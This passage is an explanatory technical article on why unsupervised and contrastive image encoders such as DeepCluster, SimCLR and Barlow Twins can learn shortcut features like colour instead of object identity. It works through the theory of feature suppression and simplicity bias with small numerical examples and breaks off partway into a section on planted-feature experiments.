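# Shortcut features in unsupervised representation learning: why networks group images by colour instead of by object

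## How networks learn image features without labels

Unsupervised representation learning trains a neural network on unlabelled data so that people can reuse the network for other tasks. In computer vision, the network, called an *encoder*, turns an image into a list of numbers, called the image's *representation*, which often has hundreds or thousands of entries. A representation can record some properties of an image, called *features*, and lose others. For example, one encoder's representations may vary mainly with the animal in the photograph, while another's vary mainly with how green the photograph is.

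An encoder trained without labels needs a substitute task, called a *proxy objective*, and it may do well on that task by learning the wrong feature. In a collection with equal numbers of red cars, blue cars, red birds and blue birds, colour and object type each divide the images cleanly in half. An encoder that records only colour could sort them into two tidy groups and still be useless for finding the birds. Colour is then a *shortcut feature*, one that is easily learned and satisfies the proxy objective but does not serve the later task.

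### Why people train without labels

The older method is supervised training, in which people first label every image. ImageNet, the standard collection for this, holds about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes. In *Deep Clustering for Unsupervised Learning of Visual Features*, Caron, Bojanowski and colleagues (2018) argued that labelling billions of images would take a tremendous amount of manual work, and that raw metadata is a poor replacement for labels because it biases the features unpredictably. Medical or satellite images may have no labels at all.

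After unsupervised training, people keep the encoder and either fit a small classifier on top of it with whatever labels they have, or fine-tune it, which means training the whole network further on those labels. Each such use is a *downstream task*, and success at it is *transfer*. In *DINOv3*, Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) trained an encoder with 7 billion parameters, mostly on 1.7 billion images from public Instagram posts. They then froze its weights and used it for object detection, segmentation and other tasks. The same method works on satellite images. According to Meta's announcement, *DINOv3* (2025), it cut the average error in estimates of tree height in a region of Kenya from 4.1 metres with the previous version to 1.2 metres.

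Reusing one representation for many tasks takes little compute, but it also spreads the representation's mistakes to those tasks. If a frozen representation does not record the object in an image, no classifier on top of it can identify it.

### DeepCluster, step by step

DeepCluster, introduced in 2018, is old by the standards of the field but easy to follow. It starts from an encoder with random weights and builds on the weak signal in that encoder's outputs. The signal exists because the encoder's architecture already responds to local patterns in an image. A classifier on top of a random network reaches 12% accuracy on ImageNet, where guessing gives 0.1%.

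1. Pass every image $x_n$ through the encoder $f_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, and collect the representations.
2. Reduce each representation to 256 numbers with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions along which the images differ most. Whiten the result, so that all directions have equal variance and no correlation, and scale each list to length 1.
3. Run k-means, a standard algorithm that sorts points into $k$ groups by distance.
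4. Give each image the number of its group as a *pseudo-label*, and treat that number as if it were a class.
5. Train the encoder, with a classifier $g_W$ on top, to predict the pseudo-labels from randomly cropped and flipped copies of the images.
6. After one pass through the collection (an epoch), go back to step 1 with the improved encoder.

The k-means step solves

$$\min_{c_1, \dots, c_k} \; \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \; \min_{1 \le j \le k} \left\| f_\theta(x_n) - c_j \right\|^2 .$$

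Here $N$ is the number of images, and $c_1, \dots, c_k$ are the cluster centres (centroids). The inner minimum picks the centroid nearest to image $n$, and its index $j$ becomes the pseudo-label $y_n$. The outer minimum places the centroids so that the average squared distance from an image to its nearest centroid is as small as possible. DeepCluster keeps the pseudo-labels and discards the centroids.

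The training step then solves

$$\min_{W, \theta} \; \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} -\log p(y_n \mid x_n),$$

where $p(y_n \mid x_n)$ is the probability that the classifier $g_W$, working from the representation $f_\theta(x_n)$, gives to the pseudo-label. A probability of 0.9 costs about 0.1, and a probability of 0.01 costs about 4.6. This is the formula for ordinary supervised training, except that $y_n$ now comes from k-means instead of a person.

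Caron and colleagues ran the loop for 500 epochs, which took 12 days on one graphics processor. The best number of clusters was 10,000, ten times the number of ImageNet classes. Throughout training, a significant fraction of the images changed cluster from one epoch to the next.

Neither formula contains anything about objects. The pseudo-labels depend on the encoder's current output, as *Converge to Surprise* (2026) makes explicit in its account of the method. A feature that is strong in the early representations can therefore shape the clusters and then grow stronger as the encoder trains to predict them. Colour is an obvious candidate for such a feature. DeepCluster's standard version removes colour from the images before training, and its features transferred worse without that step.

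Suppose k-means splits the cars and birds into two clusters, using two numbers to represent each image. The first is +3 for red and −3 for blue, and the second is +1 for a car and −1 for a bird. Splitting by colour puts the centroids at (3, 0) and (−3, 0), with every image at squared distance 1 from its centroid. Splitting by object puts them at (0, 1) and (0, −1), with every image at squared distance 9. K-means minimises the total squared distance, so its objective favours the colour split. Whitening would shrink the first number to ±1, but the two splits would then tie, and the result would depend on where the centroids start.

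### Views and the contrastive loss

Contrastive methods use altered copies of an image, called *views*, which may be cropped, blurred or recoloured. The encoder is trained to give two views of the same photograph nearly the same representation. The random crops in DeepCluster's fifth step already work this way, since every crop of a photograph has the same pseudo-label, but contrastive methods compare the views directly, without clusters.

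SimCLR, the method that Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, introduced, is a clear case. It takes a batch of $B$ images and makes two views of each, $2B$ in all. The encoder turns each view into a representation $h$, and a small extra network, the projection head, turns $h$ into a vector $z$. For two views $i$ and $j$ of the same image the loss is

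$$\ell_{i,j} = -\log \frac{\exp\left(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_j)/\tau\right)}{\sum_{m=1}^{2B} \mathbb{1}_{[m \neq i]} \exp\left(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_m)/\tau\right)} .$$

Here $\mathrm{sim}$ is cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and −1 for two that point in opposite directions. The indicator $\mathbb{1}_{[m \neq i]}$ excludes each view's comparison with itself. The fraction is the probability of picking the true partner out of all the other views in the batch, so the loss is low when partners are close together and other views are further away. After training, SimCLR's users discard the projection head and keep the encoder.

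The temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly differences in similarity affect the probabilities. If the partner has similarity 0.9 and three other views have similarity 0.1, then with $\tau = 0.5$ the partner gets a probability of about 0.62 and the loss is 0.47. With $\tau = 0.1$, the probability is above 0.99 and the loss is close to zero. This kind of loss is usually called InfoNCE, a name from *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2018), which describes it as the loss for classifying one positive sample correctly among many.

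The choice of alterations decides which features can solve that task. Two crops of one photograph usually show the same object, but they also have a similar mix of colours. Chen and colleagues found that colour histograms alone, which count how often each pixel intensity occurs, were enough to tell images apart, and suspected that networks would exploit this. *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses* (Chen, Luo and Li, 2020) therefore treats "color distribution" and "object class" as *competing features*, since a network could use either to match the crops. Randomly recolouring the views makes the histogram a much less reliable clue.

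### Clusters with views, and masked images

Two later methods combine clustering with views. *Unsupervised Learning of Visual Features by Contrasting Cluster Assignments* (Caron, Misra and colleagues, 2020) introduced SwAV, in which the network predicts the cluster assignment of one view from the representation of another. SwAV computes the assignments batch by batch instead of for the whole collection. *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (Caron, Touvron and colleagues, 2021) introduced DINO, in which a "student" network learns to match the output of a "teacher" network on a different view. Both outputs are probabilities over a fixed number of unnamed categories, and the teacher's weights are a running average of the student's.

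Masked reconstruction learns from single images rather than pairs of views. *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners* (He et al., 2021) hid 75% of the patches in each image and trained an encoder and a small decoder to fill in the missing pixels. The loss is the mean squared error between the predicted and true pixel values in the hidden patches, so an error in colour raises it directly, whatever the object.

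These ideas are still in use. Siméoni and colleagues trained DINOv3 with DINO's loss, SwAV's method of assigning images to clusters, and a loss for predicting the learned features of hidden patches instead of their pixels.

### Three ways to measure a representation

A *linear probe* is a linear classifier trained on a frozen representation to test whether it can recover a feature. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced it as a tool for finding problems that the training loss may not reveal. For example, if a probe trained to tell cars from birds gets 98% of new images right, the representation records the object; if it gets 50%, the representation doesn't record the object in a form that a linear classifier can use. A linear probe can therefore understate what an encoder has learned. A large masked autoencoder from He and colleagues scored 73.5%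 on ImageNet with a linear probe and 84.9% after fine-tuning.

*Clustering accuracy* is the share of images with the right label once each cluster has been paired with a class in the best possible way. Vaze, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2023), in *No Representation Rules Them All in Category Discovery*, write it as

$$\mathrm{ACC} = \max_{\sigma} \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\{\hat{y}_i = \sigma(y_i)\},$$

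where $\hat{y}_i$ is the cluster of image $i$, $y_i$ its true class, and $\sigma$ runs over all one-to-one pairings. If one cluster holds 90 cars and 10 birds and the other 10 cars and 90 birds, the accuracy is 90%. With two equal classes the score cannot fall below 50%, so 50% is the floor.

*Normalised mutual information* (NMI) measures how much one grouping $A$ reveals about another grouping $B$:

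$$\mathrm{NMI}(A;B) = \frac{I(A;B)}{\sqrt{H(A)\,H(B)}} .$$

$H$ is entropy, the uncertainty about which group an image belongs to, and $I$ is mutual information, how much knowing an image's group in one sorting reduces the uncertainty about its group in the other. Sorting the cars and birds by colour gives an NMI of 0 with the object labels, and sorting them by object gives 1.

NMI and clustering accuracy can disagree when the clusters are finer than the classes. Four equal clusters of red cars, blue cars, red birds and blue birds have an NMI of about 0.71 with the object labels, but a clustering accuracy of only 50%, because each class is matched to one cluster and the images in the other two clusters count as errors. DeepCluster's 10,000 clusters are also finer than the ImageNet classes, and Caron and colleagues used NMI to compare them with the ImageNet labels. The NMI rose throughout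 training, so the clusters became more informative about objects even though the encoder was trained without labels.

### Collapse and shortcuts

An encoder can fail by giving every image the same representation, which is called *collapse*. It can also learn a shortcut, so that its representations separate images by the wrong feature.

A network that produces its own training targets risks collapsing, which means giving every image the same target. If DeepCluster put all images into one cluster, the encoder could predict every pseudo-label without learning anything about the images. To prevent this, DeepCluster splits a non-empty cluster whenever another becomes empty, and samples images evenly across clusters during training. SwAV requires each batch to spread equally over the clusters. DINO centres the teacher's output so that no one category dominates, and sharpens it so that it doesn't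 become uniform across categories.

In contrastive learning, collapse produces a high loss. SimCLR's default batch of 4,096 images gives 8,192 views. If all of them have the same representation, the true partner is one of 8,191 identical candidates and the loss is the natural logarithm of 8,191, about 9.0. An encoder that records only "red" or "blue" lowers the loss only slightly on the cars and birds, to about 8.3, because half the batch still has the same representation as the partner. But real photographs vary much more in colour, so an encoder that records a detailed colour histogram can pick out the right partner among thousands and bring the loss close to zero without recording the object.

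The safeguards against collapse don't stop a network from grouping images by colour. SwAV requires clusters of equal size, and two equal clusters of red and blue images meet that requirement just as well as two equal clusters of cars and birds. *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?* (2021) proves that an encoder can reach the minimum contrastive loss with or without a given feature, so even a perfect loss doesn't show that the feature is present.

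These are the measures for the cars and birds, using the earlier two-number representation (colour first, object second) and k-means with two clusters.

| Representation | Linear probe for object | Clustering accuracy, object | Clustering accuracy, colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed: (0, 0) for every image | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Colour only: (±1, 0) | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Colour stronger than object: (±3, ±1) | 100% | 50% | 100% |
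| Object stronger than colour: (±1, ±3) | 100% | 100% | 50% |

In the third row, the encoder's features fully represent the object and a probe can easily recover it, but clustering the images groups them by colour. Whether the encoder has failed depends on whether its user will have labels to train a classifier.

Vaze and colleagues built a larger version of the same puzzle, a set of computer-rendered scenes called Clevr-4. Each image has a shape, a texture, a colour and a number of objects, with ten possible values for each. They chose the four properties independently, so knowing an image's colour doesn't help predict its shape. Grouping the images by any one of the four properties is equally valid, but a single clustering can match at most one of these groupings.

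## What theory says about which features are learned

Several encoders may satisfy a proxy objective equally well, including some that do not represent objects. The training procedure then determines which one is learned. For simplified encoders and data, researchers have worked out which encoders satisfy the objective and which one training produces. The simplest case is the collection of red and blue cars and birds.

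### When k-means splits by colour

Suppose the four equally common types of image in the earlier k-means example lie at $(\pm a, \pm b)$, with colour on the first axis and object on the second. Splitting them by colour leaves a mean squared distance of $b^2$ to the cluster centres, and splitting them by object leaves $a^2$. The best split therefore follows whichever feature has the larger spread, whatever that feature means. The colour split beat the object split in the earlier example because $a = 3$ and $b = 1$.

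These are the mean squared distances for the possible groupings, before and after whitening.

| Grouping | Formula | $a = 3$, $b = 1$ | Whitened, $a = b = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two clusters, by colour | $b^2$ | 1 | 1 |
| Two clusters, by object | $a^2$ | 9 | 1 |
| Red cars against everything else | $\tfrac{2}{3}(a^2 + b^2)$ | 6.67 | 1.33 |
| Red cars with blue birds, blue cars with red birds | $a^2 + b^2$ | 10 | 2 |
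| Three clusters, one colour divided by object | $\tfrac{1}{2}b^2$ | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Four clusters, one for each type | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Whitening makes the colour and object splits tie, but the object split is less likely to be learned if colour takes up more directions than the object does. Suppose a third, independent number represents whether an image is light or dark. After whitening, the eight types of image sit at the corners of a cube, and the splits by hue, brightness and object tie for best, though only the object split is useful for finding birds.

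Adding clusters works better, because with four, each type gets its own centroid and the clusters recover both features. But the number of clusters needed depends on how many colours there are. Suppose colour takes the values −9, −3, 3 and 9, while the object stays at ±1. Four clusters now separate the four colours, because mixing two colours in a cluster would add far more distance than mixing cars with birds. It takes eight clusters to separate the cars from the birds in every colour. Real photographs have many more colours, which may partly explain why DeepCluster worked best with 10,000 clusters.

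### Why colour clusters reinforce themselves

DeepCluster next trains the encoder to predict the clusters, using gradient descent, the standard training method for neural networks. The *gradient* measures how fast the loss changes as each weight changes. Each training step moves the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and a weight whose gradient is zero doesn't change.

Suppose k-means has split the images by colour. Write $c = \pm 1$ for an image's colour and $o = \pm 1$ for its object, so that the pseudo-label is $y = c$. Let the encoder output the two numbers $\alpha c$ and $\beta o$, where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how strongly it represents each feature. A classifier combines them into a score $s = w_c \alpha c + w_o \beta o$, and the loss for an image is $\log(1 + e^{-ys})$. The gradients, averaged over the images, are

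$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \alpha} = -\,\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{w_c\, y c}{1 + e^{ys}}\right], \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial \beta} = -\,\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{w_o\, y o}{1 + e^{ys}}\right].$$

The product $yc$ is 1 for every image, so all the images change $\alpha$ in the same direction, whereas $yo$ is 1 for half of the images and −1 for the other half. With $\alpha = \beta = w_c = 1$ and $w_o = 0$, the gradient is about −0.27 for $\alpha$ and zero for $\beta$. If $w_o$ starts at a nonzero value, the object only adds noise to the prediction of colour, and training shrinks its contribution. After this round, the encoder therefore represents colour more strongly but not the object, so the next run of k-means starts with a larger $a$ and the same $b$.

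Whitening between rounds undoes the growth in $a$. But DeepCluster first projects each representation onto the 256 directions of greatest variance, and whitening can't restore a feature that this projection has dropped.

Real pseudo-labels rarely correlate with colour alone. If most fire engines are in the red clusters, recognising a fire engine also helps to predict the cluster, so the network could use either feature. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) explains why it may still not learn the slower feature, the object. The factor $1/(1 + e^{ys})$ in the formulas above is the probability that the classifier gives to the wrong label. Once the classifier can use colour alone to give an image's correct label a probability of 0.99, that factor is 0.01, and the image contributes almost nothing to learning any other feature.

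The paper defines this exactly for very wide networks, whose output is close to a linear function of their weights. One feature starves another if making it stronger in the data lowers the trained network's response to the other. The paper proves that this happens with two classes and two features of unequal strength, provided that training one feature affects the training of the other. In a small example, a network with 500 hidden units learned to separate two groups of points in a plane. When the points were shifted slightly so that a straight line could just separate the groups, the network used only the horizontal position. Longer training, a different optimiser and several standard regularisers did not change this.

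The term "gradient starvation" comes from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), which trained a network on photographs of brightened dogs and darkened cats. Tests on unaltered photographs showed that learning brightness had kept the network from learning any of the other features.

Training can also erase a feature the network has already learned. In *Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?*, Xue, Joshi and colleagues (2023) studied a supervised contrastive loss, which pulls together all images with the same label. They trained a network on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes that form 20 broader groups, using only the 20 group labels. A linear probe for the 100 classes improved for about 200 epochs and then got worse, while accuracy on the 20 groups never fell. Training on colour clusters could erase differences between objects in the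 same way, though the parallel is loose because DeepCluster trains a classifier and doesn't directly pull the images of a cluster together.

The loop doesn't always end with images grouped by colour. DeepCluster's clusters became more informative about objects as training went on, although its standard version removes colour from the images first. The feature that dominates at the start also depends partly on the untrained encoder's random filters.

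### What the contrastive loss requires

Contrastive methods have no clusters to reinforce, but an encoder can also minimise their loss without representing objects. *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?* proves this, starting from an exact definition of *feature suppression*. Suppose that independent features $z^1, \dots, z^n$ determine each image, and that the encoder maps every image to a point on a sphere of radius 1. The encoder *suppresses* feature $j$ if its representations have the same distribution whatever the value of $z^j$. It *distinguishes* feature $j$ if images with different values of $z^j$ always land in separate regions of the sphere.

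An encoder may neither fully separate nor suppress the object feature, for example if the regions for cars and birds partly overlap. Suppression is a worse failure than poor linear probe accuracy, because no classifier, linear or not, can then tell cars from birds better than by guessing.

Proposition 1 of the paper says that for any feature, some encoder suppresses it, another distinguishes it, and both reach the lowest possible InfoNCE loss. It assumes that each feature is spread evenly over a sphere of the same dimension as the encoder's output, and that no view of one image is identical to a view of another. It also lets the number of comparison images grow without limit. The loss then becomes, up to a constant,

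$$\mathcal{L}(f) = \frac{1}{2\tau}\,\mathbb{E}\,\|f(x) - f(x^+)\|^2 \;+\; \mathbb{E}_{x^+} \log \mathbb{E}_{x^-}\, e^{f(x^+)^\top f(x^-)/\tau},$$

where $x$ and $x^+$ are views of one image and $x^-$ is a view of a randomly drawn image. The squared distance is zero when the two views of every image have the same representation. The logarithm is smallest when the representations are spread evenly over the sphere.

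An encoder can achieve both by encoding only one feature. For example, suppose photographs of cars differ in hue (position on the colour wheel) and heading (compass direction), two independent angles that are each spread evenly around the circle. An encoder that outputs only the hue maps two views of a photograph to the same point and spreads the photographs evenly, as does an encoder that outputs only the heading. With $\tau = 0.5$, each has a loss of about 0.82, the lowest possible for outputs on a circle, whereas a collapsed encoder has a loss of 2. Since hue and heading are independent, the hue encoder suppresses heading completely without increasing its loss.

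The assumptions limit which shortcuts the result covers. It applies only to features that distinguish every image from every other, so a detailed colour histogram nearly qualifies but a plain division into red and blue doesn't. Random recolouring can also break an assumption, since a recoloured red car may look exactly like a blue one. The proposition shows only that some of the best encoders suppress features, not how often training produces such an encoder.

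### Which solution training finds

Simon, Knutins and colleagues (2023), in *On the Stepwise Nature of Self-Supervised Learning*, answered that question exactly for a simple case. They studied Barlow Twins, a method that uses pairs of views but no comparison images. It trains each of the encoder's outputs to agree across the two views, and different outputs to be uncorrelated. Their encoder is linear, which means that it multiplies the input by a matrix of weights $W$, and their slightly simplified loss is

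$$\mathcal{L} = \left\| W \Gamma W^\top - I \right\|_F^2 .$$

The matrix $\Gamma$ measures how the input features vary together across the two views, $I$ is the identity matrix, and $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries. A direction in the input has a large value $\gamma$ in this matrix if it varies a lot between images and stays the same between views. For the cars and birds, if the views don't change either feature, colour has $\gamma = a^2 = 9$ and the object has $\gamma = b^2 = 1$.

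If the encoder has a single output, with weight $w_c$ on colour and $w_o$ on the object, the loss is $(9w_c^2 + w_o^2 - 1)^2$. This is zero for an encoder that uses only colour, with weights $(w_c, w_o) = (1/3, 0)$, and for one that uses only the object, with weights $(0, 1)$. An encoder can therefore again minimise the loss without using the object.

Training breaks the tie. If a direction starts with a small weight $s(0)$, its weight stays small until about the time

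$$t = \frac{-\log\left(s(0)^2\,\gamma\right)}{8\gamma}$$

and then grows quickly to its final value. With $s(0) = 0.01$, colour takes off at time 0.10 and the object would take off at 1.15, almost twelve times later. By then colour has already brought the loss of a one-output encoder to zero, so nothing pushes the encoder to learn the object. An encoder with two outputs learns both features eventually, but if training stops between those two times, it has learned only colour.

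The colour solution also has smaller weights, 1/3 compared with 1, because a feature that varies widely needs less amplification. Simon and colleagues proved that, in general, the zero-loss solutions built from the strongest directions have the smallest *norm*, the square root of the sum of the squared weights. They also showed that training from small random weights ends at one of these *minimum-norm* solutions. This is one precise form of *simplicity bias*, the tendency of networks to learn the simplest function that fits the objective.

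The choice of views affects $\gamma$, and so can change which feature the network learns first. If random recolouring reduces the correlation between the colours of two views to $\rho$, without changing how much colour varies overall, then colour's $\gamma$ falls to $9\rho$. The network learns the object first once $\rho$ is below 1/9. With milder recolouring, it would learn colour more slowly but still before the object.

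Simon and colleagues also trained deep networks with Barlow Twins, SimCLR and a related method, VICReg. The networks learned their representations one dimension at a time, as the linear theory predicts, most clearly when the initial weights were small. This supports the idea that networks learn features in order of strength, but it doesn't show whether the early dimensions represent colour or something else.

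Xue and colleagues asked when the minimum-norm solution of a contrastive loss leaves out the feature that people want. In their model an input is

$$x = y\phi_1 v_1 + (y_{\text{sub}}\phi_2 + \mu_2)\, v_2 + \rho_k\phi_k v_k + \xi ,$$

where the vectors $v$ are perpendicular directions of length 1, each standing for one feature. In their illustration, $y = \pm 1$ is dog or cat and $y_{\text{sub}} = \pm 1$ is fluffy or not. Each picture also has one background feature, chosen at random from $v_3, \dots, v_K$, and $\rho_k = \pm 1$ could mean grass or forest. The constants $\phi$ set the strength of each feature, $\mu_2$ is an offset that they set to zero for these results, and $\xi$ is noise. In the basic version of the model, two views of a picture share everything except the noise.

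The encoder is linear, $f(x) = Wx + b$, with $p$ outputs. In place of InfoNCE, Xue and colleagues used the spectral contrastive loss, which is easier to analyse:

$$\mathcal{L} = -2\,\mathbb{E}\left[f(x)^\top f(x^+)\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[\left(f(x)^\top f(x^-)\right)^2\right].$$

It rewards large dot products between two views of one picture and penalises them between randomly paired views.

Their Theorem 5.1 covers encoders with too few outputs. List the variance that each feature contributes to the data:

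$$1,\;\; \phi_1^2,\;\; \phi_2^2,\;\; \frac{\phi_3^2}{K-2},\;\dots,\;\frac{\phi_K^2}{K-2} .$$

The leading 1 corresponds to the encoder's constant term, and the background variances are divided by $K - 2$ because each background appears in only one of every $K - 2$ pictures. Suppose that $p \le K$ and that $\phi_1^2$, the variance of the dog-or-cat feature, is not among the $p$ largest numbers. Then, with high probability, some encoder with the lowest possible loss represents the dog-or-cat feature, but the minimum-norm encoder gives it a weight of exactly zero.

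Suppose an encoder has four outputs but the data has five features, which are two backgrounds with variance 3 each, fluffiness with variance 2, a constant with variance 1, and dog or cat with variance 0.5. The loss is the same whichever feature the encoder leaves out, but each feature it keeps adds 1 divided by its variance to the squared norm. Leaving out the dog-or-cat feature gives a squared norm of 1/3 + 1/3 + 1/2 + 1, or about 2.17, while leaving out the constant instead gives about 3.17. The minimum-norm encoder therefore records the backgrounds and the fluffiness but can't tell a dog from a cat.

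Xue and colleagues checked this by training linear encoders with gradient descent while raising the strength of one background feature. The weight on the class feature dropped once the background feature's variance exceeded the class feature's. When the two were equal, gradient descent could find either kind of solution.

With $K + 1$ outputs there is room for every feature, and this kind of suppression goes away. Theorem 5.4 describes another kind, which persists however many outputs the encoder has. It needs two conditions:

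- The number of possible backgrounds is much larger than the square of the number of pictures, so that almost certainly no two pictures share one. With 1,000 pictures and 100 million backgrounds, the expected number of matching pairs is about 0.005.
- The views preserve the background exactly but slightly disturb the class feature, as a crop might cut off part of a dog.

The background then identifies every picture perfectly and is the same in both views. The class feature doesn't help identify the picture any further, and giving it any weight would make the encoder's outputs for the two views differ, so the minimum-norm encoder gives it a weight of zero. The theorem holds for any disturbance of the class feature, however small, because it describes the exact minimum of the loss. Real training stops short of that minimum, so a very small disturbance would probably matter less.

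Both theorems hold for linear encoders trained with the spectral loss. For deep networks, Xue and colleagues offer experiments instead of proofs. Even in the linear case, the theorems describe the minimum-norm solution, and nobody has shown that gradient descent always finds it. The problem is a form of matrix factorisation, and researchers still dispute whether gradient descent on such problems leads to small weights or to some other kind of simplicity. Simon and colleagues partly answer this question for a related loss and small initial weights.

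### Three explanations for suppression

Researchers disagree about why contrastive learning suppresses features. Li, Fan and colleagues (2020), in *Addressing Feature Suppression in Unsupervised Visual Representations*, blamed failed optimisation. An encoder with few outputs has to discard information about the image. Adding outputs that are always zero to the best such encoder leaves the dot products, and so the loss, unchanged, and Li and colleagues prove that the gradient is still zero. A larger encoder can therefore get stuck at a solution that discards features.

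It would also gain little by leaving. In the limiting loss given earlier, with $\tau = 0.5$, the lowest possible value is 0.82 for outputs on a circle and 0.60 for outputs on an ordinary sphere. It falls to about 0.02 with 100 outputs and about 0.01 with 200, so an encoder that uses only 100 of its 200 outputs can already be within about 0.01 of the minimum.

The weak point in Li and colleagues' result is that gradient descent doesn't necessarily get stuck where the gradient is zero. Their result allows such a point to be either a local minimum, where every small change raises the loss, or a saddle point, where some small changes lower it. For example, a circle of points around the equator of a sphere is a saddle point, since moving the points towards the poles spreads them out and lowers the loss. Small random disturbances usually carry gradient descent away from saddle points. The proof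 also assumes that the loss of the small encoder curves upwards in every direction. Strictly, that can't be true, because rotating all the representations together leaves the loss unchanged.

Proposition 1 is a more basic objection, because better optimisation won't necessarily help if an encoder can suppress features at the true minimum. *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?* concludes that the possibility of suppression is "built into" the loss. In its SimCLR experiments on images with planted features, encoders with a lower loss tended to represent colour better but shape and texture worse. If failed optimisation were the only cause, we would expect the opposite. The evidence is confounded, though, because the encoders were trained with different temperatures and different ways of choosing comparison images, either of which could have changed the features directly.

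Xue and colleagues accept that the loss has both kinds of minimum, and they say the simplicity bias of gradient descent determines which kind training reaches. That is compatible with Proposition 1, which leaves this open. It is also compatible with a weaker version of the failed-optimisation argument, in which training learns the strong features first and stops before it learns the weak ones. The linear model of Simon and colleagues behaves this way when training ends early.

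Some experiments also suggest that the loss formula alone doesn't determine which features are learned. *Learning the Unlearned* (2024) compared SimCLR with MoCo-v2, another contrastive method, which draws its comparison images from a queue of earlier batches. The training images combined handwritten digits with photographs from the CIFAR collection. A linear classifier identified the CIFAR photograph 10% of the time from SimCLR's representations, no better than guessing among ten classes, and 77% of the time from MoCo-v2's. Both methods use an InfoNCE-type loss, so something else in the training caused most of the gap. The methods differ in several ways, so the comparison doesn't show which difference was responsible.

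Supervised networks choose between features in a similar way. In *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Yunis (2026) trained classifiers on images that pair a digit with a CIFAR photograph. The classifiers ignored the photograph, which was harder to learn than the digit. Yunis then trained more networks in rounds, using a method based on the dominant directions of the weights. Networks from late rounds held substantially more information about the photograph than those from early rounds. The photograph was therefore learnable, which favours an explanation based on training over one based on the data or the size of the network.

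*Whence the Voice?* (2026) extends the simplicity-bias account to networks that learn to match sounds with parts of an image. When a scene has two sources of sound, the one that starts with the better match takes over and the network stops learning about the other. Part of this effect comes from the training method, which masks out weaker matches and so amplifies any early lead. The paper also credits Xue and colleagues with showing that gradient descent suppresses weaker features, but their proof is about minimum-norm solutions, and they present the extension to gradient descent as likely but unproven.

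Present evidence suggests that the loss allows an encoder to suppress some features, and that the training process strongly influences which ones it learns. Failed optimisation is less convincing as the main cause, because it would require encoders to get stuck at points that training could probably move them away from.

### Simplicity and the amount of data

Small weights are only one way to define simplicity. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, define it by description length, the number of bits needed to write something down. Their theory concerns supervised learning, where people provide the labels. To send someone the labels of $N$ images, one can first send a model that predicts them and then send corrections wherever its predictions are poor. Leaving out the part that no model can avoid, the expected cost is

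$$L(p) + N \cdot \mathbb{E}_x\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(p^*_x \,\|\, p_x\right).$$

Here $L(p)$ is the number of bits needed to describe the model $p$. The other term is the number of extra bits needed per image because the model's predictions $p_x$ differ from the true probabilities $p^*_x$. The theory predicts that a network will behave like the model with the lowest total.

The model is described only once, but the total length of the corrections grows with every image. Suppose a colour model takes 100 bits to describe and needs 0.3 bits of corrections per image, while a shape model takes 1,000 bits and needs 0.1. With 1,000 images, the colour model takes 400 bits in total and the shape model 1,100. With 10,000 images, the colour model takes 3,100 and the shape model 2,000. The shape model has the shorter total once there are more than 4,500 images.

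Marty and colleagues tested the prediction on coloured handwritten digits, which networks had to sort into small and large numbers. Shape determined the answer, while colour was an easier but less reliable clue. The images also carried a watermark, which was highly predictive but required the network to memorise many patterns. As the data grew, networks switched from colour to shape, and in other settings from shape to the watermark. Across these settings, the predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976.

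This is strong quantitative support, but the measure of simplicity is close to what it predicts. Marty and colleagues estimate $L(p)$ from how many examples a network needs to learn a feature in isolation, so a "simple" feature is one that the network learns quickly. Their theory also covers only models that use one feature at a time, whereas real networks shifted gradually between features and used mixtures near the switching points.

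The same reasoning suggests that more data may not help clustering. In the supervised test, shape eventually replaced colour because it predicted the labels better. If the labels are colour clusters, a colour model wastes no bits per image. Its total overhead stays at $L(p)$ however large $N$ becomes, so a more complex model of objects never has a lower total. The effect of more data is less clear for a contrastive loss, because a larger batch contains more images with similar colours, and telling them apart may require other features.

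Marty and colleagues suggest that unsupervised pretraining could make robust features easier to learn later, since the pretrained weights already contain much of the structure. This benefit depends on which features pretraining has kept, so a later classifier does not get it from an encoder that has suppressed the object's features.

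## Experiments with competing features planted in the data

The theorems about suppression cover linear encoders and idealised data, so they leave open what deep networks do with images. To find out, researchers build image collections that contain two features under their control. A typical experiment has four steps:

1. Put two features into every image, such as a photographed object and a handwritten digit, and choose them independently, so that neither helps to predict the other.
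2. Make sure that both features survive the cropping and recolouring that produce the views, so that the encoder could use either one to match them.
3. Train encoders without labels on several versions of the collection, making one feature easier to use each time and leaving the other alone.
4. Freeze each encoder and train a separate linear probe for each feature.

Probes are easy to interpret when colour and object are independent in the data. In ordinary photographs, a probe might identify a fire engine from its red colour alone. With independent features, a probe can identify the object only if the encoder's representation contains information about it other than colour.

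Researchers can also train a supervised network on the same images to check whether the planted feature has simply made the object hard to see. Testing an untrained network shows how much a probe can recover before any learning.

### Digits printed over photographs

For *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses*, Chen and colleagues built three datasets with competing features. To make one of them, DigitOnImageNet, they printed nine copies of a handwritten MNIST digit at fixed positions on each ImageNet photograph, so most random crops contain at least part of a copy.

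The more different digit images the training set contains, the more useful the digit is for telling photographs apart. With only ten digit images and a batch of 1,024 photographs, each photograph shares its digit image with about 102 others. With all 60,000 MNIST training images, the average falls to about 0.02, so the digit image almost always identifies the photograph.

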